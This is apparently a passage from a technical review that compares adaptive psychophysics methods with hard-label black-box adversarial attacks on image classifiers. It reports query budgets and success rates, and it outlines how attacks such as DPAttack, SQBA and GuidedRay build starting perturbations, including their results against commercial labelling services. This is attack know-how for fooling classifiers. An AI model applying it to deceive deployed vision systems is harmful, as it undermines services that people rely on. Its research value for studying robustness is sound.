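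| Trial | Speed | Answer | Change before the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | right | none |
| 2 | 2.26 | right | down 20% |
| 3 | 1.81 | right | none |
| 4 | 1.81 | wrong | up 10% (first reversal) |
| 5 | 1.99 | right | none |
| 6 | 1.99 | right | down 5% (second reversal) |
| 7 | 1.89 | wrong | up 5% (third reversal) |
| 8 | 1.98 | right | none |
| 9 | 1.98 | right | down 5% (fourth reversal) |
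| 10 | 1.88 | right | none |
| 11 | 1.88 | right | down 5% |
| 12 | 1.79 | wrong | up 5% (fifth reversal) |

Experimenters often estimate the threshold by averaging the speeds at the later reversals. The last three reversals average 1.89 degrees per second, which is 0.39 degrees per second faster than the slower pattern.

Twelve trials give a poor measurement. Manning and colleagues ran two such staircases of 32 trials each, mixed together, and added 16 easy trials to catch lapses of attention. They then fitted a psychometric function to all the answers. In their simulations, inattention biased the average of the reversals more than it biased a fitted curve. The staircases still failed for some of the 89 participants. Nine had estimated thresholds outside the range of speeds tested, and two had fitted curves that sloped the wrong way.

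### QUEST and QUEST+

A one-up two-down staircase bases each move on the last one or two answers. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli introduced in 1983, uses all the answers so far. It assigns a probability to every possible value of the threshold and uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each trial.

To illustrate the update, suppose the threshold is 1, 2 or 4 units, each equally likely at first. The observer answers correctly 98% of the time at twice the threshold, 75% at the threshold and 55% at half the threshold. The experimenter shows a stimulus of 2 units.

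| Possible threshold | Before the trial | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 43.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 32.9% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 24.1% | 62.5% |

A wrong answer changes the probabilities far more than a right one, because an observer can often answer correctly by guessing. The experimenter then chooses the threshold that now looks most likely for the next trial, as King-Smith et al. (1994) describe for this type of method. That would be 1 unit after a right answer and 4 units after a wrong one. A real QUEST run considers many closely spaced values instead of three.

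The probabilities also show how precise the estimate is so far. In *Validation of the adaptive scan method in the quest for time-efficient methods*, Lelo de Larrea-Mancera, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2023) used the mean of the distribution as the estimate and its standard deviation as a measure of confidence. They applied QUEST to answers collected with other adaptive methods to see how early each of those methods could have stopped.

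QUEST estimates only the threshold. Psi, from 1999, also estimates the slope, and picks the stimulus expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Watson's *QUEST+* (2017) extends the procedure to any number of stimulus dimensions, unknown parameters and possible answers. The gain is large if the experimenter knows the right formula. One example is the contrast sensitivity function, which describes how faint a pattern of stripes a person can see at each stripe width. Hou et al. (2015) cite a test in people with amblyopia (lazy eye) in which an adaptive method of this kind measured the curve in 50 trials with a standard deviation of 0.24 log units, a factor of about 1.7.

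QUEST+ must store a probability for every combination of parameter values. With 20 values per parameter, three parameters give 8,000 combinations and eight give 25.6 billion. DiMattina (2015), in *Fast adaptive estimation of multidimensional psychometric functions*, studied faster versions of Psi because the standard one becomes intractable in many dimensions. Such work removes a limit on what a computer can calculate between trials, which lets experimenters use adaptive methods on larger problems, but a yes/no answer still carries at most one bit.

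### One staircase measures one direction

A staircase raises or lowers a single quantity, which the experimenter chooses beforehand. Manning and colleagues, for example, varied only speed. In an attack, the corresponding quantity is the size of a perturbation whose direction θ is already fixed. A staircase could find the distance g(θ) at which the classifier's answer changes, replacing the binary search that OPT and RayS use for this step. The method for choosing the next direction would stay the same.

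The simple up-down rule suits this purpose best. The experimenter weakens the perturbation each time the observer says "crocodile" and strengthens it each time the observer says "banana". The staircase settles at the decision boundary, where the observer is equally likely to say either name. If "crocodile" is treated as the correct answer, the one-up two-down rule would settle beyond the boundary, where the observer says "crocodile" 70.7% of the time.

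With a human observer, a staircase improves on binary search. Binary search can locate a boundary to one part in 256 with eight correct answers, but a single wrong answer makes it discard the half that contains the boundary. If each answer is right 75% of the time, an experimenter would have to ask each of the eight questions 21 times, 168 trials in all, for a 95% chance of getting all eight right. A staircase recovers from a wrong answer because later answers move it back toward the boundary.

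Precision depends on the method. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated observers judging depth and compared six methods over 60 to 120 trials. Two variants of Psi that focus on the threshold and treat the others as nuisance parameters did best. With 60 trials they were about as precise as ordinary Psi with 120. After 120 trials they were 3.6 times as precise as the traditional design with stimuli fixed in advance. In one simulation, the middle half of one variant's estimates spanned 26% after 60 trials and 15.5% after 120, which is still much coarser than one part in 256.

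The table shows how many directions a searcher can examine with 1,000 answers. The calculation for the majority vote assumes that answers are right 75% of the time and allows an error rate of 5% per check.

| What the searcher does in each direction | Answers per direction | Directions in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one check at the shortest distance so far | 1 | 1,000 |
| Classifier, binary search to one part in 256 | 8 | 125 |
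| Person, one check by majority vote | 9 | 111 |
| Person, threshold in 20 trials, as in the smell study | 20 | 50 |
| Person, threshold in 64 trials, as in the motion study | 64 | 15 |

Measuring a few directions precisely is an inefficient use of an attacker's queries. If the boundary is flat, as in the previous section, and the measured distances are exact, each distance gives the component of the boundary's normal in that direction, up to a common scale. Measuring m out of d perpendicular directions therefore gives m of the normal's d components, and the best estimate built from them has a typical cosine of √(m/d) with the true normal. In 972 dimensions this is 0.36 for 125 directions, 0.23 for 50 and 0.12 for 15. Using the same 1,000 exact answers for single probes at the boundary gives 0.63. Sign-OPT improved on OPT for the same reason.

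Single probes lose much of this advantage when the observer is a person. In the earlier example with noisy answers, 1,000 single probes gave a cosine of 0.24, about the same as 50 perfectly measured thresholds would give. Dividing those 1,000 trials among 50 staircases leaves 20 trials for each, which don't give a perfect threshold, so staircases would probably still do worse.

There may also be no threshold to measure. In most directions, a perturbation reaches its bound long before the observer says "crocodile", so the staircase spends its trials near that bound. When a direction has no effect on the answers, the data look like those of an observer who responds at random. Chopin and colleagues simulated such observers and counted how often each method still produced a measurable threshold. When the methods allowed for curves that rise and then fall, the traditional design produced one in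 56% to 63% of runs, and the two best variants of Psi did in about 4% after 60 trials.

Curves that rise and then fall are also a problem, because a staircase works only if stronger stimuli always make the tracked answer more likely. A growing perturbation might first make a banana look more like a crocodile and then make the whole picture look like noise. Beyond the peak in "crocodile" answers, the observer says "banana" more often, so the experimenter strengthens the perturbation and the staircase moves further from the boundary. In Chopin and colleagues' simulations, all six methods failed on such observers when they assumed a steadily rising curve, with median errors above 4,000%. Allowing for a peak brought the median error below 5%.

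### Comparing two directions without measuring either

An attacker comparing two directions only needs to know which one is better, and this takes less information than finding the distance at which each fools the classifier. *ADBA* therefore tests both directions at the same distance. It shortens the distance if both fool the classifier and lengthens it if neither does, until only one succeeds.

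The attacker should test both directions at the median distance to the boundary. Let a be the probability that the boundary in a random direction lies within the tested distance. If the two directions are independent, the boundary lies within that distance in exactly one of them with probability 2a(1 − a), which is largest, at one half, when a = 0.5. The comparison then takes two attempts on average, with two queries each, for an average of four queries. In tests on six classifiers, the version that uses the median averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, and the version that halves the interval averaged 4.3 to 4.8. RayS's binary search, which measures a distance to within 0.001, took about 10.

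The median version used 42% to 63% as many queries as RayS over a whole attack, at similar success rates. It picks candidates in almost the same way as RayS, so the gain comes from the inner step. However much that step improves, it will still need at least one query per comparison.

In the same experiments, a good attack examined roughly 100 to 400 directions per picture. The median version averaged 51 to 198 rounds, depending on the classifier, with two new directions in each. In 1,000 trials, staircases would cover 50 directions at 20 trials each, or 15 at 64 trials each. The classifiers were also sensitive to blocks of pixels, which suited the attack.

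ADBA's comparison resembles a forced-choice trial. An experimenter could alter a picture of a banana in two directions by the same amount, show both versions, and ask which looks more like a crocodile. This takes one trial instead of two queries. It also produces an answer when both versions still look like bananas, whereas a hard-label classifier would give them the same label. The search would therefore not have to start at the decision boundary, which would save the trials needed to find it.

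Each comparison would still provide little information. If the noise in the two judgments is independent, their difference has √2 times the noise of one judgment. The components of two random directions along the boundary's normal also typically differ by √2 times the size of one component. These factors cancel, so the observer is right as often as with a single probe at the boundary. In 972 dimensions, with probes ten times as long as the noise, that is about 60% of the time. The comparison also measures something slightly different from what the attacker wants. People may agree that one banana has more of a crocodile's texture than another without being any closer to calling it a crocodile.

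### Adapting over several dimensions

QUEST+ requires a formula for the psychometric function, and nobody has one for complicated stimuli. Gaussian-process methods instead assume that the function is smooth, so similar stimuli get similar answers. The experimenter chooses a kernel, which specifies how quickly the answers become less similar as stimuli grow further apart. After each trial, the method estimates the answer probabilities over the whole stimulus space and selects the next stimulus where the expected information gain is largest.

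Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024), in *NEST*, replaced the Gaussian process with a small neural network retrained after every trial. They compared it with QUEST+ and several Gaussian-process methods on simulated observers with one to eight stimulus dimensions. QUEST+ did best on one- and two-dimensional functions for which it had the right formula. On a four-dimensional function, QUEST+ had an error of 111 summed over the run, compared with 44 for NEST. The Gaussian-process methods depended heavily on the kernel. With the same rule for selecting stimuli, three kernels gave errors of 58, 101 and 130. In eight dimensions, two Gaussian-process methods that look ahead to the effect of the next answer learned faster at first, but NEST had a lower error at the end.

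Bruin and colleagues also ran NEST with stimuli spread at random, to isolate the benefit of choosing them adaptively. Adaptive choice reduced the summed error by 33% on one two-dimensional function, but by only 3% to 4% on two others. The reduction was 42% on the four-dimensional function and 6% on a six-dimensional one. The benefit depends on the shape of the function, and there is no sign in these tests that it grows with the number of dimensions.

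In experiments with people, the savings look much larger. Six observers reported which side of the screen a faint striped pattern appeared on. Its visibility depended on three quantities, including stripe width and distance from the centre of gaze. NEST needed 354 trials per person on average. A five-dimensional experiment with five observers, which also varied how the pattern changed over time, took 731 trials and 60 to 80 minutes per person. An earlier study of the same problem used about 5,000 trials and 240 minutes.

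The earlier study ran a separate adaptive procedure for each of 162 combinations of stimulus values, at about 31 trials each. One more dimension with three values would have raised the total to 486 combinations and about 15,000 trials. A smooth model avoids this multiplication because each answer also provides information about neighbouring combinations. With NEST, the number of trials therefore grows more slowly with dimension than it does with a grid. But attacks on classifiers don't use grids. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT already combine answers from many directions into one estimate, and when the answers are exact, the number of queries needed for this kind of averaging grows only in proportion to d.

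NEST also maps the whole function, which an attacker doesn't need. Its five-dimensional experiment took 146 trials per dimension. If that rate held at 972 dimensions, which nobody has tested, the map would take about 142,000 trials.

Reining, Turon and colleagues (2024) provide a closer parallel to an attack in *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions*. They looked for the boundary between faces that people call male and faces they call female. They described photographs of faces by about 500,000 numbers each, reduced these to 15 dimensions, and made new faces by morphing between existing ones. Their model has a flat boundary, with 15 weights for its orientation and three more parameters for its position and for the highest and lowest response rates. Fitting this model is the same problem as estimating the normal of a decision boundary from yes/no answers.

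In simulations, choosing each face adaptively reduced the uncertainty about the boundary two to three times as fast as choosing faces at random. With human observers, it was at least twice as fast. Reining and colleagues also found that the algorithm stayed fast and reliable in up to 50 dimensions, but they report the size of the saving only for 15 dimensions.

The counting argument from the previous section also applies to adaptive searches, so it limits how much further they could reduce the number of answers needed. To reach a cosine of 0.5, any method needs at least about 0.21d exact answers, while plain averaging needs 0.52d, so adaptive choice can reduce the number by at most a factor of about 2.5. It could save more when answers are noisy, because plain averaging is then much further from the limit.

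Reducing the search from 500,000 dimensions to 15 helped Reining and colleagues' experiment far more than choosing faces adaptively did. They could reduce the dimensions because it is reasonable to expect perceived gender to depend on the main ways in which faces vary. Nobody has a comparable list of directions in which a faint perturbation might make a person mistake a banana for something else.

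### Asking fewer questions, and picking the best stimulus

Other adaptive methods save trials by leaving out uninformative questions. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) used a set of 15 trivia questions to measure how much each of 200 people knew about a subject. Their system selected the question with the highest expected information gain and stopped when no remaining question was expected to add enough information. Participants answered 9.9 questions on average. In a simulation based on people who had answered all 15, the adaptive test used an average of 9.6 questions and kept 96% of the information from the full set.

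Adaptive testing used 30% to 40% fewer questions to estimate a single unknown, the person's ability. At that rate, 1,000 adaptive trials would be about as precise as 1,400 to 1,700 ordinary ones. Most of the omitted questions were very easy or very hard, so their answers were predictable. Attacks that probe at the decision boundary already avoid predictable answers, so they would gain less.

Gautheron and colleagues' second experiment is more like the outer step of an attack, because it searches for the most effective stimulus, in this case the trivia question that best separates people with a college education from people without one. Each of the 200 participants answered five questions, for a total of 1,000 answers. The system favoured questions that had looked promising so far but kept trying uncertain ones. In simulations, it identified the best question up to three times as often as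 a design that divided the answers evenly among the questions.

One version had only 15 candidates and the other had 30, and every method did worse with 30. The system treated the questions as unrelated, so it learned nothing about one from answers to another and had to try each several times. A search among perturbations has far more candidates, so it can succeed only if the effect of one direction helps to predict the effects of others, as it does near a flat boundary.

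### What a constant factor is worth

The next table compares the measured savings. The last column shows how each affects the growth in cost as the number of dimensions rises.

| Method | Dimensions | Compared with | Measured saving | Growth with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best variants of Psi, Chopin and colleagues | 1 | ordinary Psi | about half the trials | not applicable |
| *ADBA*, median version | all pixel values | RayS | 37% to 58% fewer queries | unchanged |
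| Gaussian processes, in Bruin and colleagues' simulations | 4 | QUEST+ | about half the error with the best kernel | slower than a grid |
| NEST, Bruin and colleagues | 5 | a separate procedure per combination | 85% fewer trials | slower than a grid |
| Adaptive choice of faces, Reining and colleagues | 15 | random choice | uncertainty falls at least twice as fast | no change shown |
| Adaptive test, Gautheron and colleagues | 1 | all 15 questions | 30% to 40% fewer trials | not applicable |

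One can't multiply these savings together, because several of them save trials in the same way, by avoiding questions with predictable answers. Even a generous total would extend the search only modestly, because the number of trials grows roughly as d² when answers are noisy and probes have a fixed length. A tenfold saving therefore allows only about three times as many dimensions. The figures below give the largest search dimension in which averaging reaches a cosine of 0.5, using the earlier formula with probes ten times as long as the noise.

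| Trials, or their equivalent after savings | Largest search dimension |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 390 |
| 3,000 | 710 |
| 10,000 | 1,330 |
| 119 million | 150,528 |

An observer who gives 1,000 answers could thus search about 390 dimensions without an adaptive method, and about 1,330 if an adaptive method made each answer ten times as useful. A full-sized colour picture has more than a hundred times 1,330 dimensions. The experimenter would still have to choose beforehand which 1,330 to search, and the estimate would be useless if people's weaknesses lay in other dimensions.

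## How often attacks on classifiers succeed within a thousand queries

By the calculations above, 1,000 exact answers give only a poor estimate of the boundary's normal when all 150,528 numbers in a picture may vary. Attackers still fool most undefended classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries, because they start with patterns that classifiers are known to handle badly and search a much smaller set of changes.

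### Success rates at small budgets

When budgets of 10,000 or 100,000 queries were usual, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Bayes attack, which aims to fool classifiers from hard labels with at most 1,000 queries. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduced SQBA, which saves queries by using a surrogate model. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then introduced DPAttack, which did better without a surrogate, and tested it on more than 15 networks.

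The table gives the percentage of pictures on which each untargeted attack succeeded within the budget. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Attack | Target model and pictures | Norm and bound | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | VGG-16, ImageNet | l2, 10% of the picture's own size | 2.2 | 10.2 | 24.0 | 40.8 |
| SQBA | VGG-16, ImageNet | l2, 10% of the picture's own size | 65.5 | 69.2 | 73.3 | 80.9 |
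| SQBA | EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | l2, 10% of the picture's own size | 33.8 | 38.2 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| Bayes attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | l-infinity, 0.05 | at least 36 | at least 55 | at least 61 | 67.5 |
| Bayes attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | l2, 5 | at least 7 | at least 14 | at least 17 | 20.1 |
| DPAttack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | l-infinity, 0.05 | 66.0 | 75.0 to 83.5 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| DPAttack | ViT-B-32, ImageNet | l-infinity, 0.05 | 48.0 | 65.0 to 75.5 | 84.5 | 92.5 |
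| DPAttack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.05 | 51.0 | 78.5 | 92.0 | 97.0 |
| DPAttack | large CLIP model, ObjectNet | l-infinity, 0.05 | 50.0 | – | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| DPAttack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | l2, 5 | 18.0 | – | 32.0 | 44.5 |
| DPAttack | adversarially trained WideResNet-50, ImageNet | l-infinity, 0.05 | – | – | – | 48.5 |
| SQBA | adversarially trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | l2, 10% of the picture's own size | – | – | – | 22.5 |

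Where the table gives a range, the two numbers are the success rates at 200 and 300 queries. The "at least" figures are calculated from the average number of queries per success. In the l-infinity test, the Bayes attack averaged 46 queries per success, so at most 46/500, or 9.2%, of its successes can have taken 500 queries or more. The attack therefore succeeded on at least 61% of all pictures in fewer than 500 queries.

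Park and colleagues limit the l2 size of a perturbation to a tenth of the picture's own l2 size, so a brighter picture allows a larger change. If the pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, the limit is 19.4, which is also the l2 size of a change of 0.05 to every value. The bound in these rows is therefore roughly as loose as in the l-infinity rows. An l2 bound of 5 is about four times tighter.

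On ResNet-50, older attacks come close to DPAttack once they have 1,000 queries. In the test by Liu and colleagues, RayS (2020) succeeded on 89.5% of the pictures within 1,000 queries and ADBA (2024) on 93.5%. Within 100 queries, RayS succeeded on 25.0% and ADBA on 49.5%, compared with 66.0% for DPAttack. Most of the recent progress has come at query budgets small enough that a human observer could complete as many trials in a few minutes.

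Each of these tests used 200 pictures, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way for a success rate of 66%, and 2 or 3 points for 97.5%. In the same tables, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 23.0% with 3,000 queries to 21.0% with 5,000, which is a sign of this noise because a larger budget cannot make an attack worse. DPAttack's lead over ADBA at 100 queries is far too large to be due to chance, but its 4-point lead at 1,000 queries could be due to chance.

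Success also depends very much on the model attacked. Within 500 queries, DPAttack fooled Inception v3 on 87.0% of the pictures, ConvNeXt on 68.0% and DeiT, a transformer, on 62.0%. Liu and colleagues tested the CLIP model on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual settings, where it names 77.4% of the pictures correctly. Attacks of 1,000 queries succeeded 78.5% of the time, which would leave about 17% of the pictures correctly named. Fooling the model on all 200 pictures took a budget of 40,000 queries.

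Tightening the bound has a larger effect than any of these differences between networks. On ResNet-50, DPAttack's success rate within 1,000 queries falls from 97.5% at an l-infinity bound of 0.05 to 44.5% at an l2 bound of 5. DPAttack changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. If it does so in the l2 test too, an l2 bound of 5 lets it change each value by about 0.013, close to the l-infinity bound of 0.01 that Wichmann and Geirhos proposed for a test on people. At that bound, the attack would then succeed somewhat less than half the time against an undefended network, with any wrong answer counted as a success.

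### Coarse patterns and a smaller search space

The Bayes attack searches over at most 972 numbers, the smaller search dimension in the calculations above. For an l-infinity bound, the attacker arranges the numbers as a small picture and enlarges it to full size, so each number sets the change for a square of about 12 by 12 pixels. For an l2 bound, the numbers are the strengths of low-frequency wave patterns, which rise and fall only a few times across the picture.

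Shukla and colleagues tested whether the kind of pattern matters or only the number of dimensions. They ran the attack on ResNet-50 with an l2 bound of 20, once with coarse waves and once with random vectors, keeping the number of dimensions nearly the same. The attack succeeded on 66.7% of the pictures with coarse waves and 33.3% with random vectors, so having fewer dimensions is only part of the explanation. The coarse patterns seem to contain a larger share of the boundary's normal than random ones do, so a search limited to them leaves out less of it.

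The best pattern also depends on the norm. Enlarged squares succeeded more often than waves under an l-infinity bound of 0.05 (67.5% against 59.2%), but waves succeeded more often under an l2 bound of 20 (66.7% against 59.5%). Shukla and colleagues suggest that this is because enlarging a small picture leaves its l-infinity norm unchanged, while converting wave strengths into pixels preserves the l2 norm.

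DPAttack takes its starting pattern from the picture itself, without making a query.

1. The attacker divides the picture into square blocks, for example of 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine waves. JPEG compression uses the same description.
2. For each kind of wave, the attacker measures how much its strength varies from block to block. In photographs, coarse waves usually vary most.
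3. The attacker draws random wave strengths with the same amount of variation and converts them back into pixels.
4. From the result, the attacker keeps only the signs. Every number in the picture will go up or down by the same amount.

The resulting pattern consists of patches in which all signs are the same. On ResNet-50, it reached the decision boundary at a median l-infinity distance of 0.069, compared with 0.341 for ordinary random noise and 0.533 for the all-positive direction with which RayS begins. An attack that starts from this pattern therefore typically needs to reduce the distance only slightly to meet a bound of 0.05.

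During the search, the attacker flips the signs of whole groups of patches and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. RayS and ADBA also flip blocks of signs, but they cut the list of pixel values into equal lengths regardless of the pattern. Their blocks often mix values that should be flipped with values that should not, so the effects partly cancel. Keeping the patches whole also reduces what the attacker has to consider from 150,528 pixel values to about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 units, for blocks of 4, 8 or 16 pixels a side.

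Even 6,000 units outnumber the queries in these tests, but the attacker does not need the right sign for every unit. Flipping the signs of large groups first can be enough to bring the boundary within the bound. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on score-based attacks in which correct signs for the top 20% to 30% of the gradient's entries were enough to fool classifiers more than 70% of the time.

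### Search and the first guess

An attacker may learn little from the classifier's answers before succeeding, as the Bayes attack shows. Like some adaptive experiments on people, it uses a Gaussian process to choose each new query. Shukla and colleagues give a perturbation the value 0 if it fools the classifier and −1 if it does not. The attack stops at the first success, so every value collected before then is −1.

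Fitting a model to identical values doesn't show which direction is better. It only reduces the model's uncertainty near perturbations that have already failed, so the attacker picks the next perturbation away from all the earlier ones. This is in effect a random search that avoids repeating itself, and it still fooled ResNet-50 on two thirds of the pictures.

The pictures must differ greatly in how hard they are to attack, because the successful attacks took only 46 queries on average. If all pictures were equally hard, each new pattern would have the same small chance of working on any of them. To succeed on 67.5% of the pictures within 1,000 queries, that chance would have to be about 0.11%, and the successes would take about 410 queries on average, nine times the actual figure. On many pictures, a large share of coarse patterns at full strength fools the classifier, so the attacker soon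 finds one, while on others hundreds of varied patterns fail.

Sign-OPT, an attack that does learn from each answer, was not better within 1,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues restricted it to the same kind of coarse waves. With an l2 bound of 20, it succeeded on 56.0% of the pictures and used 903 queries per success, while the Bayes attack succeeded on 66.7% and used 55 queries per success. Sign-OPT starts with a large perturbation and has to shrink it, and it often runs out of queries before the perturbation is within the bound.

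For DPAttack, the successes within the first ten queries roughly measure how good the starting guess is, since ten queries allow little more than trying the starting patterns at a few strengths. The next table uses a version with a fixed block size, because the version in the first table uses about 15 queries to choose a size for each picture. Liu and colleagues report the fixed-size version for the size that gave the best results, a choice made with hindsight. The bound is again 0.05 in the l-infinity norm.

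| Target model | Within 10 queries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Share of successes that came in the first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.0% | 62.0% | 95.5% | 39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 32.5% | 62.0% | 98.5% | 33% |
| Large CLIP model | 21.5% | 44.5% | 77.0% | 28% |
| ViT-B-32 | 18.5% | 44.5% | 89.5% | 21% |

On these networks, between a fifth and two fifths of the successes needed almost no search. The rest needed more, and the search was more productive than the Bayes attack's, which failed on a third of the ResNet-50 pictures within 1,000 queries.

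Search also matters more when the bound is tight. On ResNet-50, about two thirds of the attacks that succeeded within 1,000 queries at an l-infinity bound of 0.05 had succeeded within 100. At the tighter l2 bound of 5, only 40% had. The success rate at that bound rose from 44.5% within 1,000 queries to 63.5% within 5,000.

Liu and colleagues varied the start and the search separately, with a budget of 500 queries. They tried several starting directions and grouped the signs either into equal blocks, as in ADBA, or into intact patches, as in DPAttack.

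| Starting direction | ViT-B-32, equal blocks | ViT-B-32, intact patches | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50, equal blocks | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50, intact patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| All signs positive | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack's start | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

Starting from DPAttack's initial guess instead of random noise raised the success rate on ViT-B-32 by 15 to 25 percentage points. With equal blocks, though, DPAttack's guess was hardly better on ViT-B-32 than making all signs positive, and it was worse on the adversarially trained network. An elaborate guess helps only if the search leaves the guess's patches whole, so no single percentage can separate the contributions of the two.

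### Where the good guesses come from

In SQBA, the attacker calculates a gradient on a surrogate model, which is another network, and uses its signs as the first direction. A binary search then finds the target's decision boundary along the line back to the original picture. Next, the attacker calculates gradients on the surrogate at several points along the perturbation and chooses the one that brings the picture closest to the original while keeping the wrong label. The attacker estimates the boundary's normal with random probes, as in HopSkipJump, only when these directions stop helping, and uses about a tenth as many probes per step as HopSkipJump does.

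This guess accounts for most of the attack's success when it fits the target. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, SQBA fooled VGG-16 on 65.5% of the pictures within 100 queries and 80.9% within 1,000. HopSkipJump, which had no such guess, fooled it on 2.2% within 100 queries and 40.8% within 1,000. Using Inception v3 as the surrogate instead of ResNet-18 moderately reduced SQBA's success within 100 queries, to 57.6%.

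DPAttack and the Bayes attack use no surrogate, but their starting patterns also rest on knowledge of other networks. Liu and colleagues added noise to one kind of wave at a time in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and recorded how much each classifier's output worsened. They chose how to build the starting pattern after seeing that classifiers tended to be sensitive to the waves that vary most in ordinary photographs. The tested networks included ResNet-50 and ViT-B-32, which they later attacked.

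For ViT-B-32, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness. Yet the starting pattern worked twice as often on ResNet-50 as on ViT-B-32 within ten queries, so the stated reason for the recipe cannot fully explain the pattern's success. The pattern's coarse, blocky texture may matter more than the exact mixture of waves.

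A guess can also fit one network too closely. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only the kind of wave to which ResNet-50 was most sensitive, success on ResNet-50 within 50 queries was 8.5 points higher than with the more general recipe, which worked on many networks. But success on ViT-B-32 dropped by as much as 21 points.

Liu and colleagues also tried DPAttack on four commercial online image-labelling services whose inner workings they did not know, with an l-infinity bound of 0.05. It succeeded on every picture with Google's and Imagga's services, on 90% with Baidu's and on 75% with Tencent's, using about 20 queries per success. ADBA succeeded on 53% with Google's service. These percentages are hard to compare with the others, because a service that chooses among many overlapping labels may change its top label more easily than an ImageNet classifier does. But they show that a guess developed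 on public networks can also work on unknown ones.

Some of the queries behind these results are not counted in any budget. Shukla and colleagues used a separate set of pictures to choose the size of the search space and other settings before they began counting. The fixed block size in DPAttack was likewise chosen by comparing results across whole test runs. An attacker can make such preparatory queries once and use the result on every later picture. In an experiment on people, the preparation would also take trials, though other observers could do them.

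### Adversarially trained models

Good first guesses help much less against adversarially trained models. Park and colleagues attacked two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the same surrogate, an ordinary GoogLeNet. Within 1,000 queries, SQBA fooled the undefended version on 79.2% of the pictures that version had classified correctly, but the adversarially trained version on only 22.5%. HopSkipJump, which had no surrogate, reached 22.1% on the trained version, so the surrogate's guess added almost nothing. On a second adversarially trained network, MobileNet-V2, SQBA reached 31.9% and HopSkipJump 27.6%, a difference of about 4 percentage points.

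Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The undefended ResNet-18 classified 93.1% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained one 67.2%. Under attack, the undefended network's accuracy would fall to about 19% and the adversarially trained one's to about 52%.

Newer attacks have barely raised the success rate on adversarially trained models. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 44.5% of the ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries, ADBA on 45.0%, and DPAttack on 48.5%, or 50.5% with a fixed block size. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, RayS succeeded on 20.5%, ADBA on 20.0%, and DPAttack on 21.0%, or 22.5% with a fixed block size. With 200 pictures per test, these differences are too small to show that any attack is better than another. Liu and colleagues do not state the bound for the CIFAR-10 test, so the two models are hard to compare.

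The success rate of about 50% on ImageNet depends heavily on the l-infinity bound. DPAttack succeeded within the budget on 27.0% of the pictures at a bound of 0.03, 48.5% at 0.05, 73.0% at 0.08 and 86.5% at 0.10. Only the 0.03 bound is within the range covered by the model's training, because its developers had trained it to resist changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

A black-box attack can fail because the search was too short or because no adversarial example exists within the bound. A white-box attack on the same model at the same bound would help to distinguish these cases, since its success rate would be a practical ceiling for a black-box attack, but Liu and colleagues give no such rate for their trained models. DPAttack's results suggest indirectly that more queries would not have helped much. With a fixed block size, it succeeded on 50.5% of the ImageNet pictures within 500 queries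 and on the same percentage within 1,000. The search had stalled, either because it was near the ceiling or because flipping groups of signs could not find the remaining adversarial examples.

### Targeted attacks

All the rates so far count any wrong answer as a success. When the attacker chooses the wrong class beforehand, even finding a starting point is hard, because a random change almost never produces one particular label out of hundreds. *GuidedRay* tested this on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, the attacker picked a target class and a second photograph, then recorded whether each number in the second photograph was higher or lower than in the original. The attacker then changed the original in the direction of these differences, trying 200 strengths up to the largest possible change. The classifier named the target class at one or more strengths for 0.5% of the pictures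 when the second photograph showed an unrelated class, and for 10.1% when it showed the target class.

The attack therefore begins with a photograph of the target class. The attacker varies it by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing the colours, turns each version into a direction of plus and minus signs, and tests that direction with a single query. The first direction that produces the target label becomes the starting point for the RayS search. The next table shows how often this targeted attack succeeded within an l-infinity bound.

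| Target model and pictures | Bound | Photographs of the target class | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 1 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.2 | 1 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.2 | 30 | 36.2% | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

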